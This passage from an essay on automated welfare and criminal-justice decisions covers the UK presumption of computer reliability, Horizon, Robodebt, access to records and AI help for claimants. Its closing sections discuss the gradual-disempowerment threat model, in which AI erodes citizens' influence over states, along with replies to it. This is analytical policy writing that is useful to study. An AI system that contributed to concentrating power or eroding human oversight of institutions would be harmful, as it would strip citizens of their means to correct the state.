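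The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record the same worry about requiring proof in every case. The committee approved narrower changes, on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, and sent them to ministers to discuss with the peers. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made that June, did not include them.

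The Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, the floppy-disk system it used before Horizon. The Labour peer Lord Beamish (Kevan Jones) said in the same debate that the appellant had died and that her elderly husband was still waiting (Hansard).

For benefit claimants, the presumption matters most if the state prosecutes them for fraud. It would not have saved Robodebt, because the computer did what officials had programmed it to do and the method itself was wrong. Horizon's faults were malfunctions that outsiders could not see. With a learned model, the two are hard to tell apart. All such models flag some innocent people, so a model that wrongly flags someone may be working as its designers expected, and the defendant may have no malfunction to prove.

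Two proposals would deal with this by requiring scrutiny of the method's reliability. In the United States, a committee of the federal courts has proposed that machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness should meet the standard for expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments (draft in US Courts, 2025). In Britain, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes three levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for complex probabilistic systems, and would place the burden of proof on the prosecution.

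### Vendors and changing models

Journalists and campaigners may still have to sue to obtain records of new AI programmes. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people, has begun using AI in prior authorisation, the decision whether to approve a treatment before a patient receives it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for information about the programme and had obtained records by October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that they show further problems. Seven months is slow, but the programme was still new when the records arrived, whereas Rotterdam had stopped using its model long before reporters received it.

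Private suppliers add another obstacle, because an agency may say that it does not own the model or that the details are a trade secret. Idaho claimed trade secrecy even for a formula it had built itself. An agency that rents a language model may not know exactly what the supplier changed in an update. Reporters who spend a year obtaining one version could find that the agency has since replaced it several times. The French campaigners already have this problem, since the fund has published its new code but not the version they sued over.

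Reporters can partly avoid the problem by asking for outcomes instead of code. The journalists who exposed the Dutch student grant checks needed only lawyers who would describe their clients. Data on whom an agency refused and what happened on appeal stays useful after the model changes, if the agency records which version of the model produced each decision.

### Claimants who cannot compare cases

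Robodebt's victims recognised the same calculation in one another's letters. If an AI agent refuses two people's claims because of the same fault, it may still give them different reasons, and each could reasonably conclude that the problem was their own paperwork.

Personalised decisions would therefore make it harder to find a pattern in separate complaints. Even when the rule was uniform, finding one took volunteers and a lawyer with dozens of files. Personalised decisions would also make a repeat of England's results day less likely. Students there could compare two grades for the same course, but a person who receives 14 hours of home care has no second figure showing what a better system would have given. An agency could publish typical outcomes for people in similar circumstances, but critics could use them against it.

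### AI on the claimant's side

Claimants, lawyers and reporters can use AI too, and the main cases show which obstacles it could remove. They do not show how much difference this would make, because the people in them faced their debts and cuts before language models could draft a competent appeal.

A language model can explain a debt letter, compare it with payslips, find the relevant law and draft an appeal in minutes. This would have eased much of the burden that kept Robodebt recipients from challenging their debts. Only about 400 of the 794,000 false debts, or one in 2,000, reached external review. If such help had raised the rate to one in 100, the tribunal would have received about 7,900 cases. The department could concede a few hundred debts without attracting attention, but thousands of concessions would have been hard to hide and would have cost it much of the money it hoped to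 recover.

But AI can't help someone who never opened the notice, or whose former employer has closed and left no payslips. It can also invent a legal precedent, and a claimant who relies on it may lose the case. Agencies can use the same software to answer appeals, and if they automate faster than claimants do, the extra appeals may only produce more automated refusals. A claimant who consults a chatbot instead of an online group might also win without learning that thousands of others had the same problem.

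Reporters and inquiries would gain more. AI could find contradictions in a collection of documents like the Robodebt royal commission's far faster than a team of lawyers. It could also run thousands of invented claimants through a model. But the main obstacle in these cases was getting documents such as the Palmen memo and the Australian legal advice. AI makes evidence easier to analyse, so it helps most where the law already forces agencies to disclose that evidence.

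### Legislators and elections

Members of parliament can question a minister, but the minister's answer depends on what officials know. Ministers responsible for an AI agent could often truthfully say, as officials in Arkansas did, that they knew of nobody who could explain it, and legislators could not accuse them of hiding anything.

Legislatures have more power before a system starts. They can require agencies to keep every version of the system, record the reasons for each decision and publish results by group, and they can refuse to fund systems that do not comply. The safeguards adopted so far cover only part of this, and some have not taken effect. Elections are an imprecise way to correct a system, although the change of government in Australia led to the royal commission. Voters are less likely to blame ministers for a refusal if they cannot tell whether it was wrong.

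### Gradual disempowerment

A more fundamental worry is that deeper automation may give governments less reason to respond to any of these channels. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army, and a government that mistreats them too badly loses their cooperation. The paper suggests that this implicit pressure may matter more than the explicit control citizens have through elections.

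AI could weaken people's influence over the state. If machines do most of the work, states will collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. If software runs the administration and the police, there will be fewer employees who might object to an order or refuse it. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their people. Elections and oversight boards might continue, but the boards could need AI to understand what the state's AI was doing. In the extreme case, people would lose all influence over the state without anyone having planned it.

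*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to the paper, accepts that states would have less incentive to care about citizens whose labour they did not need, but disputes that everyone would lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, the people who lead governments and own companies should stay in control, so power would more likely become concentrated among a few people. The notes add that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that oversight might work if everyone had an AI representing their political interests.

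This reply matters for the future of humanity but offers little reassurance to someone on benefits. A claimant whom the state no longer needs is in much the same position whether a small elite or nobody controls the software. The argument about time is also uncertain. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that the institutions building advanced AI will already be using weaker AI, which will have changed their incentives. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks that stopping the process would take unprecedented coordination, because competing nations and firms will use whatever works best.

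Another objection is that the argument leaves out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) writes that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so a trend towards catastrophe can stall or reverse. The quick reversal in England supports this view. Robodebt supports it less, because its victims also organised early without winning a quick reversal. People can be expected to resist, but their success depends on whether the government has a reason to give way.

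The cases offer a limited test of whether that reason has to be economic. Arkansas's home care recipients were disabled or elderly, and few could have put pressure on the state by withholding taxes or labour. They still won in court, because the law gave them rights that did not depend on their usefulness and a legal aid group enforced those rights. But the state still depended on most of its other citizens, who also staffed its courts and legislature. Norway is a somewhat better comparison for the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It has remained a democracy despite a large oil income, probably in part because its institutions were already strong before it found oil. If that explanation is right, the courts, legal aid services and disclosure laws that exist before governments automate more deeply will matter a great deal.
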